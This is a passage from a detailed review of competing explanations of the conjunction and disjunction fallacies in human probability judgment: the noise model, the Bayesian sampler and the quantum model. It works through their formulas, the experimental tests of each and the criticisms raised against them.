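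The source model that Jarvstad and Hahn tested has no report of the form "A or B". One could add such a report and assume that unreliable sources prefer vague claims. Suppose an unreliable source would assert "feminist" 50% of the time and "feminist or bank teller" 90% of the time. With the earlier priors of 0.80 and 0.82, the formula gives 0.92 for "feminist" and 0.91 for the disjunction. The fallacy disappears if the two rates of assertion are equal.

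These explanations don't account for the fallacies that Carlson and Yates's second study found with unrelated events, because participants had no description to judge and neither event supported the other.

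## Coherent beliefs reported with noise or from small samples

In two models, people understand the question and hold coherent beliefs, but the fallacies arise when they turn those beliefs into numbers. In probability theory plus noise, people miscount the cases they remember. In the Bayesian sampler, they recall only a few cases and adjust their estimates to allow for the small sample.

### Misreading remembered cases

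Costello and Watts model memory as a store of episodes. Each episode has a mark for every event, including compound events such as "frost and a late train": 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. To judge an event's probability, a person counts its 1s and divides by the number of episodes. But the person misreads each mark, taking a 1 for a 0 or a 0 for a 1, with some probability d below one half.

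Suppose the event happened in a share P of the episodes. The person correctly reads a 1 in (1 − d)P of them and wrongly reads a 1 in d(1 − P), so the average estimate is

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = P + d − 2dP.

Noise pulls average estimates towards 0.5. The errors don't cancel out for a rare event, because it has many more 0s to misread than 1s. With d = 0.2, an event that never happened gets an average estimate of 0.20, and one that always happened gets 0.80.

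Suppose A has an underlying probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has one of 0.08. With d = 0.2, the average estimates are 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.26 for A and 0.08 + 0.20 − 0.032 = 0.248 for the conjunction. A's average is still higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.02 to 0.012. If the person counts 100 episodes, single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04 around these averages. The estimate for the conjunction is then higher than the estimate for A about 38% of the time, and the two tie another 7%.

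The same formula explains other known biases. People avoid extreme estimates, as it predicts. When they estimate the probabilities of several mutually exclusive causes of death one by one, the total exceeds their estimate for all the causes together. In the model, this excess grows by d with each added cause. For an event and its negation, the distortions are equal and opposite, so the average estimates still add up to 1.

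The model also explains why errors in the heart-attack problem became less common when Tversky and Kahneman assigned the two facts to different men. Suppose 10% of men have had a heart attack, 70% of those men are over 55, and 30% of all men are over 55. The conjunction has a probability of 0.07 for one man, but only 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 for two unrelated men. Since 0.07 is closer to 0.10, the probability of a heart attack alone, noise will reverse the order of the two estimates more often for one man than for two.

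Noise of this kind can make people rate "A and B" above A at most half the time. Such reversals are most likely when A never happens without B, so that A and "A and B" are equally probable. Both estimates then vary around the same average, and each is equally likely to be higher, which is why *Surprisingly Rational* sets a ceiling of 50%. The ceiling applies only to a comparison with one particular part, as in the two-option Linda problem. If researchers count a conjunction rated above either part, and all three probabilities are equal, the conjunction will exceed at least one part two times in three.

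In an experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, participants judged whether countries had populations above the median, answering every question twice. Under the model, averaging a person's two answers should remove some of the random error and so some of the fallacies, but the fallacies became more frequent. *Surprisingly Rational* attributes this to the coarse response scale, which moved in steps of 10%. Many single answers tied, and averaging broke the ties, sometimes in the wrong direction. In a simulation with the same scale, averaging raised the rate of conjunction fallacies from 16% to 19% and of disjunction fallacies from 15% to 19%. If the model is right, averaging many more answers must lower the rate again wherever the underlying probabilities differ, so an experiment with more repetitions would be a stricter test.

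### Sums in which the noise cancels

The addition-law test gives the model a chance to fail. Add to the example an event B with a probability of 0.80, so that "A or B" has a probability of 0.82. With d = 0.2, the average estimates for B and "A or B" are 0.68 and 0.692, and

0.26 + 0.68 − 0.248 − 0.692 = 0.

On average, each estimate is (1 − 2d) times the underlying probability, plus d. For any pair of events A and B, the four d's cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), leaving (1 − 2d) times a sum that is zero for coherent probabilities. The model therefore allows frequent fallacies in single answers but no average departure from the addition law.

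*Surprisingly Rational* tests this with two experiments on Irish weather. In the first, 83 participants judged how likely events such as "cloudy" and "frosty" were on a random day, along with 12 pairs joined by "and" or "or". About half gave probabilities, and the rest gave a number of days out of 100. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of the 996 cases and the disjunction fallacy in 51%. Yet the addition-law sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, less than one standard error from zero. The sums did not differ significantly between people who committed many fallacies and people who committed few.

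The second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs of events, added statements such as "cold and not windy". This allowed eight sums that coherent probabilities would all make zero. In the model, the average of each sum depends on how many d's are left over:

| Sum | Predicted average | Observed average (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
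| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.37 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.51 |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.50 |
| P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d | 26.23 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d | 52.72 |

The students committed the conjunction fallacy in 46% of cases and the disjunction fallacy in 40%. The four sums with a single d left over are close together, which fits the model well and suggests a misreading rate of about 25%. The sums in the last two rows are about twice as large because each is the total of two sums above it (22.51 + 26.23 = 48.74, for example), so the doubling adds no further support for the model.

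The first two rows are less favorable to the model. Costello and Watts pool them and report an average of −0.01, but the model predicts zero for each sum separately. If the 594 values of each sum are independent, both averages are more than three standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. The published figures also can't all be right, because the second sum is given as 3.82 but should equal both the third minus the fourth, which is 2.86, and the sixth minus the fifth, which is −0.27. The deviations from zero are small compared with the 25-point biases in the rest of the table, but the pooled average is so close to zero because they largely cancel.

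Weighted averaging produces this cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that no heuristic could do so unless it already contained the addition law. Suppose a person judges "and" by giving 70% of the weight to the less probable event, and judges "or" by giving 70% to the more probable one. For probabilities of 0.10 and 0.80, the results are 0.31 and 0.59, which add up to 0.90, the same sum as the original probabilities. Each event's weights in the two judgments add up to 100%, so the addition law holds exactly, although the person follows no rule of probability. In their later paper, Costello and Watts acknowledge that the weighted-averaging model of Nilsson and colleagues also predicts a zero here.

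They also separate the two accounts by how noise affects the number of fallacies. In the averaging model, random error sometimes pushes the estimate for a conjunction below the estimate for its less probable part, so more noise should mean fewer fallacies, whereas in their own model it means more. They estimated each student's d from the last six sums in the table, and students with a higher d did commit more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57) and more disjunction fallacies (0.43). But anyone who rates "A and B" too high or "A or B" too low, for whatever reason, gets a higher d from these sums, so the correlations partly result from how d is calculated. A better measure of noise would be how much a person's answers change when the same question is repeated.

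Crupi and Tentori raise a different objection, that judgments biased by noise are still systematically biased. Costello and Watts agree, but they call the underlying process rational because its answers would be correct without noise.

### More noise for compound events

The original model can't explain a fallacy rate of 85%, or average ratings that put the conjunction above one of its parts. In 2016, Costello and Watts therefore proposed that people misread compound events at a higher rate, d', than simple events. With d' = 0.3, a conjunction with a probability of 0.08 gets an average estimate of 0.08 + 0.30 − 0.048 = 0.332. A simple event with a probability of 0.10 still gets 0.26, so even the averages show the fallacy. With 100 episodes, about 86% of individual pairs of answers would show it too.

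The ceiling is gone, but the model still has limits. The average estimate for the conjunction exceeds the average for A only if

(d' − d) × (1 − 2P(A and B)) > (1 − 2d) × (P(A) − P(A and B)).

The conjunction's underlying probability must therefore be below one half and nearly as high as A's. Pairing an unlikely event with a very likely one tends to meet both conditions.

Costello and Watts compared simulations of the new model with Fisk and Pidgeon's 1996 data on 29 conjunctions from ten scenarios, including Linda. The simulations fit the data best with d = 0.05 and d' = 0.065.

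| Events | Single fallacies, observed | Single fallacies, simulated | Double fallacies, observed | Double fallacies, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 36.5% | 32.3% | 19.3% | 3.1% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 61.2% | 57.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Both unlikely | 29.7% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |

The model's rates of single fallacies match the observed rates well, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points per conjunction. For each of the 29 conjunctions, though, the program used whichever underlying probability best matched that conjunction's fallacy rate. Costello and Watts reply that the laws of probability confined each choice to a range of about 0.15, so the model could have fitted only a tiny share of all possible data. But even that range is wide enough to fit almost any single-fallacy rate up to the model's maximum. Their simulated memory held 250 episodes, so estimates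 varied very little, and small changes in a conjunction's probability had large effects on its fallacy rate. If A has a probability of 0.20, lowering the conjunction's probability from 0.20 to 0.15 reduces the expected fallacy rate from about 63% to about 4%.

The simulation reproduces how often people commit the fallacy, but it fits the sizes of their ratings, which the program did not try to match, much worse. For the ten pairs of a likely and an unlikely event, people rated the conjunction 0.096 above its less probable part on average, while the simulated difference was 0.005. A smaller simulated memory might help, because more variable answers would allow a larger d' without pushing the fallacy rate close to 100%. Double fallacies would remain a problem, because they are most common when both events are likely, and extra noise then usually pulls the conjunction down towards one half,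 away from its parts.

Extra noise also changes the addition-law test. The average estimates for A and B add up to (1 − 2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + 2d. Coherent probabilities for "A and B" and "A or B" have the same total as those for A and B, so their average estimates add up to (1 − 2d')(P(A) + P(B)) + 2d'. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves

2(d' − d)(P(A) + P(B) − 1).

In the running example, this is 2 × 0.1 × (0.90 − 1) = −0.02. The sum should be positive for pairs of probable events and negative for pairs of improbable ones.

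Costello and Watts found this pattern when they went back to their first weather experiment. With the probability and frequency questions taken separately, 19 of the 24 average sums had the predicted sign. The sums had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings of A and B added together, but this is partly automatic because those ratings are added in calculating each sum. The ratings of "A and B" and "A or B" are subtracted, so chance errors in them should produce a negative correlation. The sums' correlation with these ratings was still positive, at 0.43, which is better evidence for the model. As far as Costello and Watts can see, weighted averaging doesn't predict this positive correlation.

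Morier and Borgida's Linda ratings are harder to explain. The ratings for "feminist" and "bank teller" added up to 1.09 and those for the two compounds to only 0.96, so the addition-law sum was 0.13. Extra noise moves the compounds' total from 1.09 towards 1, which is the right direction, but can't move it below 1. The addition-law sum would therefore be at most 0.09, even if people read the compound marks at random. With d = 0.2 and d' = 0.3, it would be 0.03, which leaves 0.10 unexplained. That is about 1.6 standard errors if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, so these data are only weak evidence against the model.

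### Few samples and a cautious prior

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same averages without any misreading. They start from the fact that people recall or imagine only a few cases before answering. In their example, players at a fairground throw balls at a coconut on a stick. Someone who remembers only one throw, a hit, would conclude by plain counting that every throw hits. An estimate based on so few cases should be more cautious.

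In the model, the caution comes from a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before any cases come to mind. Zhu and colleagues use a symmetric beta distribution, which has the same effect as adding b imaginary cases in which the event happens and b in which it doesn't. If the event happens in S of N samples, the estimate is

(S + b) / (N + 2b).

With b = 1 and one remembered throw, the estimates are 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 1/3 for a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues accept this incoherence because, if the prior is roughly right, the cautious estimates are closer to the truth on average than plain frequencies.

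On average, S equals NP, so the average estimate is (NP + b) / (N + 2b). If d = b / (N + 2b), then N / (N + 2b) = 1 − 2d, and the average becomes (1 − 2d)P + d, which is the noise formula. The apparent misreading rate d could therefore be a sensible correction for small samples.

The sampler needs its own special treatment of compound events to produce the fallacy in average ratings. Zhu and colleagues suggest that checking two statements in each imagined case takes longer, so people sample fewer cases. Suppose b = 1, and people sample eight cases for a single event but three for a conjunction. An event with a probability of 0.10 then gets an average estimate of (0.8 + 1) / 10 = 0.18, while a conjunction with a probability of 0.05 gets (0.15 + 1) / 5 = 0.23. With eight samples for both, the conjunction would average 0.14, below the single event's 0.18.

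The example also depends on the prior. Zhu and colleagues estimated a realistic prior from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British English, and found b = 0.27. With that value, the same samples give average estimates of 0.125 for the event and 0.119 for the conjunction, so the averages no longer show the fallacy.

A deeper problem is that the model corrects samples from coherent beliefs with an incoherent prior. The model uses the same prior for every question, so it starts "A", "A and B" and "A and not B" each at one half, even though the last two probabilities have to add up to the first. Someone with no information about two events should start their conjunction at one quarter. In the example, with b = 1 again, that would lower the estimate for the conjunction from 0.23 to (0.15 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.13. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that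 a consistent prior would remove the average incoherence if people drew equally many samples for each question. They suggest that people use one prior for everything because it is simpler, and because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound.

### Conditional judgments

The two models predict the same average ratings for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, so those averages cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for conditional questions, such as how probable ice is on a frosty day. In the noise model, a person goes through remembered days, sometimes misreading the marks for ice and frost, and divides the number of days that seem both icy and frosty by the number that seem frosty. In the sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and then estimates the probability of ice the same way as for any other question.

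Suppose ice and frost each have a probability of 0.10 and occur together with a probability of 0.08, so the true probability of ice given frost is 0.80. With d = 0.1, the sampler's average estimate is 0.74. The noise model gives about 0.43, because many of the days read as frosty had no frost.

The difference shows up in sums such as

P(ice given frost) × P(frost) + P(ice given no frost) × P(no frost) − P(ice).

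This quantity is zero for coherent probabilities and averages zero under the noise model. The sampler gives about 0.05 in the example, and a negative value when the events are closely related and both probable.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 participants about English weather, using "icy" and "frosty" as the improbable pair and "normal" and "typical" as the probable one. They computed four such sums for each pair, and seven of the eight differed reliably from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 participants, the noise model those of 18, and plain counting those of one.

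These words are near-synonyms, though, so people may hear "normal or typical" as two labels for one thing. None of the models fitted the ratings of disjunctions with one negated part, such as "icy or not frosty". Leaving out all disjunctions reduced the sampler's share of participants only slightly, from 68% to 63%.

In an earlier experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked 84 people about more loosely related pairs, "cold" with "rainy" and "windy" with "cloudy". The sums were close to zero, as the noise model predicts, but the deviations the sampler predicts were too small to detect. The sampler fitted 52 participants best and the noise model 32. They also collected ratings for "warm" and "snowy" but did not analyze them, although strongly related pairs are needed to tell the models apart.

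Even if one model clearly predicted answers to conditional questions better, that wouldn't settle whether noise or a prior distorts the estimates. Zhu and colleagues point out that one could change the noise model so that people imagine only frosty days and then misread some of them. Its averages would then equal the sampler's for every type of question.

### How much answers vary

The spread of a person's answers offers a more direct test. Suppose an event never occurs in a person's samples, with N = 8, b = 1 and therefore d = 0.1. In the sampler, the person answers (0 + 1) / 10 = 0.10 every time. In the noise model, the person reads eight marks with a 10% error rate and answers 0 about 43% of the time, 0.125 about 38% of the time, and higher otherwise. The average is 0.10 in both models, but only the noise model produces answers of exactly zero.

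More generally, if m is a person's average answer to a question, the variance of the answers is m(1 − m)/N in the noise model and (m − d)(1 − d − m)/N in the sampler. Plotted against m, both variances form arches, but the noise model's arch reaches the ends of the scale, while the sampler's stops short of them, and by more when samples are few. In *The samplr package*, Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) single out this relationship between mean and variance as what distinguishes the models.

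Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler fitted individual answers better than the noise model when they assumed that people draw at most 17 samples. When they allowed larger samples, the two models fitted equally well in the experiment with near-synonyms, and the noise model fitted better in the other experiment. The comparison is complicated because people often round their answers to multiples of 5 or 10, which hides the small variations that the models predict.

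Both models assume that estimates move towards 0.5, but they don't always. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* (Tee, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on dice rolls in which estimates were biased low and varied most below 0.5. A sampling model with an asymmetric prior can reproduce this pattern of variability, but the noise model can't, because it assumes that misreadings are equally likely in either direction. However, the asymmetric prior adds a parameter and weakens one of the sampling model's firmer predictions, that average estimates for an event and its negation add up to 1. If people's prior estimate for every event is below 0.5, the sum will be less than 1.

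### Samples that follow from one another

The original sampler treats each imagined case as independent of the one before. This is unrealistic because people who list animals, for example, tend to name related ones together. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that each sample depends on earlier ones. The idea comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that sample from a distribution step by step because calculating it in full would be too hard.

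The paper uses one sampling process to explain six kinds of response. Suppose someone glimpses a cloud of dots and samples possible numbers of dots. The share of samples above 25 gives the probability that there were more than 25 dots, and a yes-or-no choice follows the majority of samples. The average or the latest sample gives an estimate, and the spread of the samples gives a confidence interval. The share of samples that agree with a choice gives the person's confidence in that choice, and the number of samples determines the response time.

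For explaining the fallacies, the main gain is that the answer depends on where the search starts. A question that mentions "ing" words starts the search among words that are easy to find, which could explain why people gave higher estimates for them than for words with "n" in sixth place. Starting points might also explain the 2013 experiment in which people preferred the mountaineer who gives music lessons to the one who owns an umbrella. Zhu and colleagues concede that their original sampler can't produce this result or any effect of question order. But a theory that relies on starting points could explain any pattern of errors unless researchers can identify those points without looking at the errors.

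Most of the evidence for autocorrelated sampling comes from other tasks. For example, when people repeatedly try to reproduce the length of a sound, their errors drift, and some of these algorithms reproduce that drift. The *samplr* package for the programming language R contains several such algorithms and the original sampler, and it computes the sums from the weather experiments. It makes models easier to compare but adds no new test of the conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts used similar sums in 2018 to test their model against the quantum model. Huang and colleagues later included the sampler among the models they compared on their election data.

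### Does anything support the compound-event assumption?

Both models can exceed the 50% ceiling only by assuming that people handle compound events worse than single ones. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) objects that there is no prior reason to expect the strength of the noise to differ between the two. Costello and Watts, however, argue that compound events allow more error because deciding whether an episode is an example of "A and B" takes two decisions, one about A and one about B.

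Two decisions offer more chances for error, but not for the kind of error the model needs. Suppose A has probability 0.10, an independent B has probability 0.80, and d = 0.2 for each decision. If a person counts an episode as "A and B" only after reading both A and B in it, the average estimate for the conjunction is 0.26 × 0.68, or about 0.18. This has to be below the 0.26 for A, because every episode that passes both checks also passes the check for A. Costello and Watts's own account of conditional judgments works this way. To get 0.332 for the conjunction, they have to add an assumption that doesn't follow from making two decisions, namely that a further error affects the combined verdict as a whole and is as likely to turn a no into a yes as a yes into a no.

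They also look for direct signs of extra noise. In an experiment by Zhao, Shah and Osherson, people saw sets of colored shapes and estimated, for example, the chance that a random item was red or that it was a red square. Estimates for conjunctions varied more than those for single features and were further from the true proportions. But when the true proportion of a conjunction was 0.40, the average estimates were 0.50 and 0.51 in the two versions of the experiment, while the fitted model gave 0.42. Noise could raise 0.40 to 0.50 only if people read the marks at random, and no amount of noise could raise it to 0.51.

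In the weather experiment, the answers of participants who gave a number of days varied more for conjunctions than for single events, with average standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.16. For participants who gave probabilities, the variation was almost the same (about 0.23 and 0.22), yet the two groups committed the fallacies at similar rates. These figures also measure differences between people, who may disagree more about how often it is both cloudy and frosty than about how often it is cloudy. Detecting extra noise within one person's judgments would require asking that person the same questions more than once.

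The sampling model's version of the assumption is easier to check, because the number of samples affects more than the fallacy rates. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes a way to estimate this number from how much judgments vary. If people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, the method should find smaller samples for "A and B" than for A, even in problems where nobody commits the fallacy. Researchers could then fix both sample sizes in advance and predict the fallacy rate instead of fitting it.

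Even that wouldn't explain why errors are more common when people choose between two statements than when they estimate the probability of each. Someone who sees "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" side by side could use one set of samples for both, and no set can contain more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their earlier samples and have to draw new ones, and that they may draw fewer for a choice than for a numerical estimate. Costello and Watts expect more noise in rankings than in estimates. Both suggestions are plausible, but each adds another quantity that researchers would have to estimate from the fallacy rate itself.

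A participant in one of Costello and Watts's earlier betting experiments knew that the single event was always the better bet, but told them that "sometimes I'm really drawn to the double one, and it's hard to resist". Equal random error in the two judgments would not favor the conjunction so consistently, but more noise in judgments of conjunctions could, as could representativeness or confirmation.

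## The quantum model of 2011 and its tests

In the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, a person's beliefs form a single ordinary probability table, and the fallacies come from how people read it. The quantum model has no such single table. Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos, Riccardo Franco and Jennifer Trueblood set it out in 2011 in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*. They borrowed the rules physicists use to calculate the probabilities of measurements, in which one measurement can change the result of the next. According to the model, deciding whether Linda is a feminist changes how likely she seems to be a bank teller.

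### Belief as an arrow

A person's state of belief can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. Each yes-or-no question has two lines through the arrow's base, one for "yes" and one for "no", at right angles to each other. A perpendicular from the arrow's tip meets the "yes" line at some distance from the base, and the square of that distance is the probability of "yes". The probability of "no" is found the same way, and by Pythagoras's theorem the two add up to 1.

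If the angle between the arrow and a line is θ, the length is cos θ and the probability is cos² θ. Suppose that after reading Linda's description, someone's belief points at 0 degrees, the "feminist" line is at 25 degrees and the "bank teller" line is at 80 degrees. Then

P(feminist) = cos² 25° = 0.82

P(bank teller) = cos² 80° = 0.03.

Answering a question moves the arrow. When someone decides that Linda is a feminist, the arrow representing their belief moves to the "feminist" line, at 25 degrees. The "bank teller" line is only 55 degrees from there, so the probability of "bank teller" rises from 0.03 to cos² 55° = 0.33. One way to read this is that Linda's description makes it hard to imagine her in a bank, but feminists in general have all sorts of jobs.

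The model assumes that people judge a conjunction by answering its two questions in turn, starting with the likelier event. The probability of "feminist and bank teller" is therefore the probability of a "yes" followed by another "yes":

P(feminist, then bank teller) = 0.82 × 0.33 = 0.27.

This is nine times the probability of "bank teller" alone.

For a disjunction, the model works through the negations, since "feminist or bank teller" is false only if Linda is neither. "Not a bank teller" has a probability of 0.97 and "not a feminist" 0.18, so "not a bank teller" comes first. The two "no" lines are also 55 degrees apart, which gives

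P(feminist or bank teller) = 1 − 0.97 × 0.33 = 0.68.

This is less than the 0.82 for "feminist", so the same three angles produce both fallacies.

The order of the questions matters as much as the angles. Starting with the less likely event gives 0.03 × 0.33 = 0.01 for the conjunction and 1 − 0.18 × 0.33 = 0.94 for the disjunction, so the model predicts neither fallacy. The rule that people consider the likelier event first is a psychological assumption that doesn't follow from the mathematics. The 2011 model makes an exception when one event causes the other, and assumes that people then consider the cause first.

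### The interference term

In an ordinary probability table, "bank teller" covers two cells, tellers who are feminists and tellers who aren't, and its probability is their sum. The quantum model adds lengths instead. The part of the arrow along the "feminist" line contributes a length of 0.520 in the direction of "bank teller". The part along the "not a feminist" line contributes 0.346 in the opposite direction, so the two partly cancel:

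(0.520 − 0.346)² = 0.03.

Someone who has already settled whether Linda is a feminist has only one of these parts left. The probabilities of the two routes to "bank teller" are then the separate squares, 0.520² = 0.27 and 0.346² = 0.12, which add up to 0.39. The difference between the two calculations is the interference term:

0.03 = 0.27 + 0.12 − 0.36.

In general, (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, where 2ab is the interference term. If this term is zero, the law of total probability holds. The conjunction fallacy requires it to be negative and larger in size than the probability of "not a feminist, then bank teller", which is 0.12 here. Costello, Watts and Fisher point out in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* that this places the error in the single statement, because interference lowers the probability of "bank teller" below that of the conjunction.

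Interference arises only between incompatible questions, which a person cannot answer jointly. The model represents two compatible yes-or-no questions with four directions at right angles to each other, one for each combination of answers. The squared lengths along these directions form an ordinary probability table, such as the commuter's 0.12, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.52. The order of the frost and train questions does not change which cell a pair of answers picks out, so there is no interference and no fallacy.

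According to the 2011 paper, questions might be incompatible because people don't know the events to occur together, or because they judge each event using different background knowledge. Both reasons apply to the Linda problem. People judge whether Linda is a bank teller from what they know about graduates' careers, and whether she is a feminist from what they know about activism.

### What the model rules out

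In the model, a conjunction's probability is the probability of the first event multiplied by a number no greater than 1. The conjunction can therefore be more probable than the less likely event but never more probable than the more likely one, so the model rules out double conjunction fallacies. By the same reasoning, a disjunction can't be less probable than the less likely event.

Neither fallacy can therefore be larger than the difference between the two events' probabilities. This fits the finding that large errors usually occur when a likely event is paired with an unlikely one. Averaging implies the same limit, but the quantum model also allows a conjunction to be less probable than both of its parts. People's average ratings showed this pattern when both events were likely.

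The model also sets a tighter limit. If "feminist" has a probability of 0.82 and "bank teller" 0.03, the conjunction can't exceed 0.27, because the turn from 0 to 25 degrees can bring the belief at most 25 degrees closer to "bank teller". For Morier and Borgida's mean ratings of 0.83 and 0.26, the model allows at most 0.56 for "and" and at least 0.50 for "or". The observed ratings, 0.36 and 0.60, are well within these limits.

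Fitting both at once is harder. When each answer is a single line in a plane, the addition-law test gives

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = sin² θ × (P(A) + P(B) − 1),

where θ is the angle between the two "yes" lines. For the Linda ratings, this can't exceed 0.09, which is also the limit for the noise model with extra noise for compound events. The observed value was 0.13. Adding a third dimension, in which the answer to both questions is "no", removes the limit. With complex numbers for some of the lengths, as in quantum theory, such a model can match all four ratings exactly. But it then has four adjustable quantities for four ratings, so the match is no evidence for it.

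Double fallacies, in which people rank a conjunction above both of its parts, are a more serious problem for the model. In Tversky and Kahneman's question about the runner, 48% of students did this, and Fisk and Pidgeon found a rate of 19% for pairs of likely events. Hampton (2013), in *Quantum probability and conceptual combination in conjunctions*, raises a similar objection from research on categories. A guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish, and Hampton argues that the quantum account as presented cannot capture this.

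Defenders can attribute some double fallacies to random error, which the 2011 model allows for. Such error might explain Fisk and Pidgeon's 19%, but it can't easily explain the 48%, which is well above the one in three that chance would produce.

### When an answer is more than a line

In the plane, the angle between the "feminist" and "bank teller" lines determines every conditional probability. At 55 degrees, someone who has just said "yes" to one question has a 0.33 chance of saying "yes" to the other, whichever question comes first. In real populations the two conditional probabilities can differ greatly, since most bank tellers in a town might be feminists while very few of its feminists are bank tellers.

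Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, call the resulting equalities the Grand Reciprocity equations. The equations relate eight conditional probabilities, four for each order of the questions, and leave only one free parameter. To test them, the researchers had French students read a description and answer two yes-or-no questions. Each student answered the questions in only one of the two orders.

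The equations failed in all seven versions of the task. For example, of the 122 students who answered the accountancy question first and said that Bill was an accountant, 22 (18%) then said that he played jazz. Of the 54 who answered the jazz question first and said that he played jazz, 26 (48%) then said that he was an accountant. In the plane, the two percentages should be equal.

This result rules out only the simplest version of the model, which Franco had used in 2009 and which defenders already treated as a toy model. In the fuller versions, an answer is represented by a plane or larger space instead of a single line, and the arrow moves to the direction in that space closest to its original one. The Grand Reciprocity equations don't apply to these versions.

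The extra dimensions also let a belief retain some of Linda's description after the person answers a question. In the plane, anyone who has just said "yes" to "feminist" has a belief that lies exactly along the "feminist" line. Nothing is left of Linda's description, so they would answer the next question in the same way about any other feminist.

Busemeyer and colleagues used a version with more dimensions to answer Tentori and Crupi's objections and to fit the results on music lessons and umbrellas. But Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that each added dimension needs its own theoretical and experimental justification.

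### Asking the questions aloud

Two predictions apply to every version of the model, however many dimensions it has. One is that the order of the questions must affect the answers. In the worked example, the probability of a "yes" to "bank teller" is 0.03 if that question comes first. If the feminism question comes first, the probability is 0.39, the sum of 0.27 for "feminist, then bank teller" and 0.12 for "not a feminist, then bank teller". The rise of 0.36 is the interference term with its sign reversed. It equals the size of the fallacy (0.27 − 0.03 = 0.24) plus the 0.12. Since that added probability can't be negative, the order effect must be at least as large as the fallacy.

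The other prediction concerns how often people give different answers to the two questions, a "yes" to one and a "no" to the other. The model implies that this probability is the same in both orders. In the example, it is 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67 when the feminism question comes first and 0.02 + 0.65 = 0.67 when the bank-teller question does. This is the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. To prove it, write F and B for the operations of projecting the arrow onto each "yes", so that 1 − F and 1 − B project it onto each "no". For different answers with the feminism question first, the combined operation is

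F(1 − B)F + (1 − F)B(1 − F) = F + B − FB − BF,

because projecting twice onto the same answer is the same as doing so once. Swapping F and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order makes no difference.

The equality is the model's greatest empirical success. It has no adjustable parameters, and in 2014 Wang and colleagues found support for it across 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 respondents, that varied the order of two questions. Costello and colleagues, who reject the quantum account of the conjunction fallacy, call the model's results on question order "impressive". They also credit it with an advantage in a related task, where people hear pieces of evidence in different orders and the later evidence usually has more influence. In a study by Trueblood and Busemeyer, the quantum model explained these order effects more accurately than a leading rival, the belief-adjustment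 model.

However, the QQ equality always holds when question order has no effect, so only surveys with an order effect test it. Even a model that describes survey answers correctly could be wrong about how people judge conjunctions.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues asked students about characters from conjunction experiments. They reasoned that if people silently ask themselves whether Linda is a feminist and then whether she is a bank teller, an experimenter can ask them the same questions directly. The characters were Linda, Bill, Mr. F. from the health survey, and K., a Russian woman who might live in New York and might be an interpreter. The researchers ran the tasks on paper with 496 unpaid students, on computers with 302 paid students, and on computers with another 354 unpaid students, who were asked only about Linda.

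Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found a significant order effect in two of the seven tasks with their standard test. Since a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect, they also tested whether any effect was negligible, meaning that the data limited it to less than 10 percentage points for both questions. K. and the paid version of Mr. F. met this standard. The QQ equality failed clearly in one task, the unpaid version of Linda, where 35% of students gave different answers to the two questions when the feminism question came first and 55% did so when it came second. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues count these three tasks as refutations of the model.

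The two refutations based on small order effects are weaker than the third. A 10-point margin allows an order effect large enough to produce a small conjunction fallacy, and the researchers justified the margin partly by the variation in their own results. The model also succeeded in one case, the paper version of Mr. F., where order affected the answers significantly but the share of students who gave different answers to the two questions was nearly the same in both orders (30% and 31%).

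The raw counts contain stronger evidence against the model. The probability of "yes" to the likelier statement and then "yes" to the other is exactly what the model uses as the probability of the conjunction. To produce a fallacy, it has to be higher than the probability of "yes" to the less likely statement when that comes first. The percentages below follow from the published counts:

| Task | "Yes" to the less likely statement, asked first | "Yes" to the less likely statement, asked second | "Yes" to both, likelier statement asked first |
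|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3% | 39% | 27% |
| Linda, unpaid | 7.8% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Linda, paid | 1.3% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Bill, on paper | 19.4% | 24.3% | 10.1% |
| Bill, paid | 21.1% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Mr. F., on paper | 25.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% |
| Mr. F., paid | 16.3% | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| K., paid | 16.8% | 12.2% | 6.8% |

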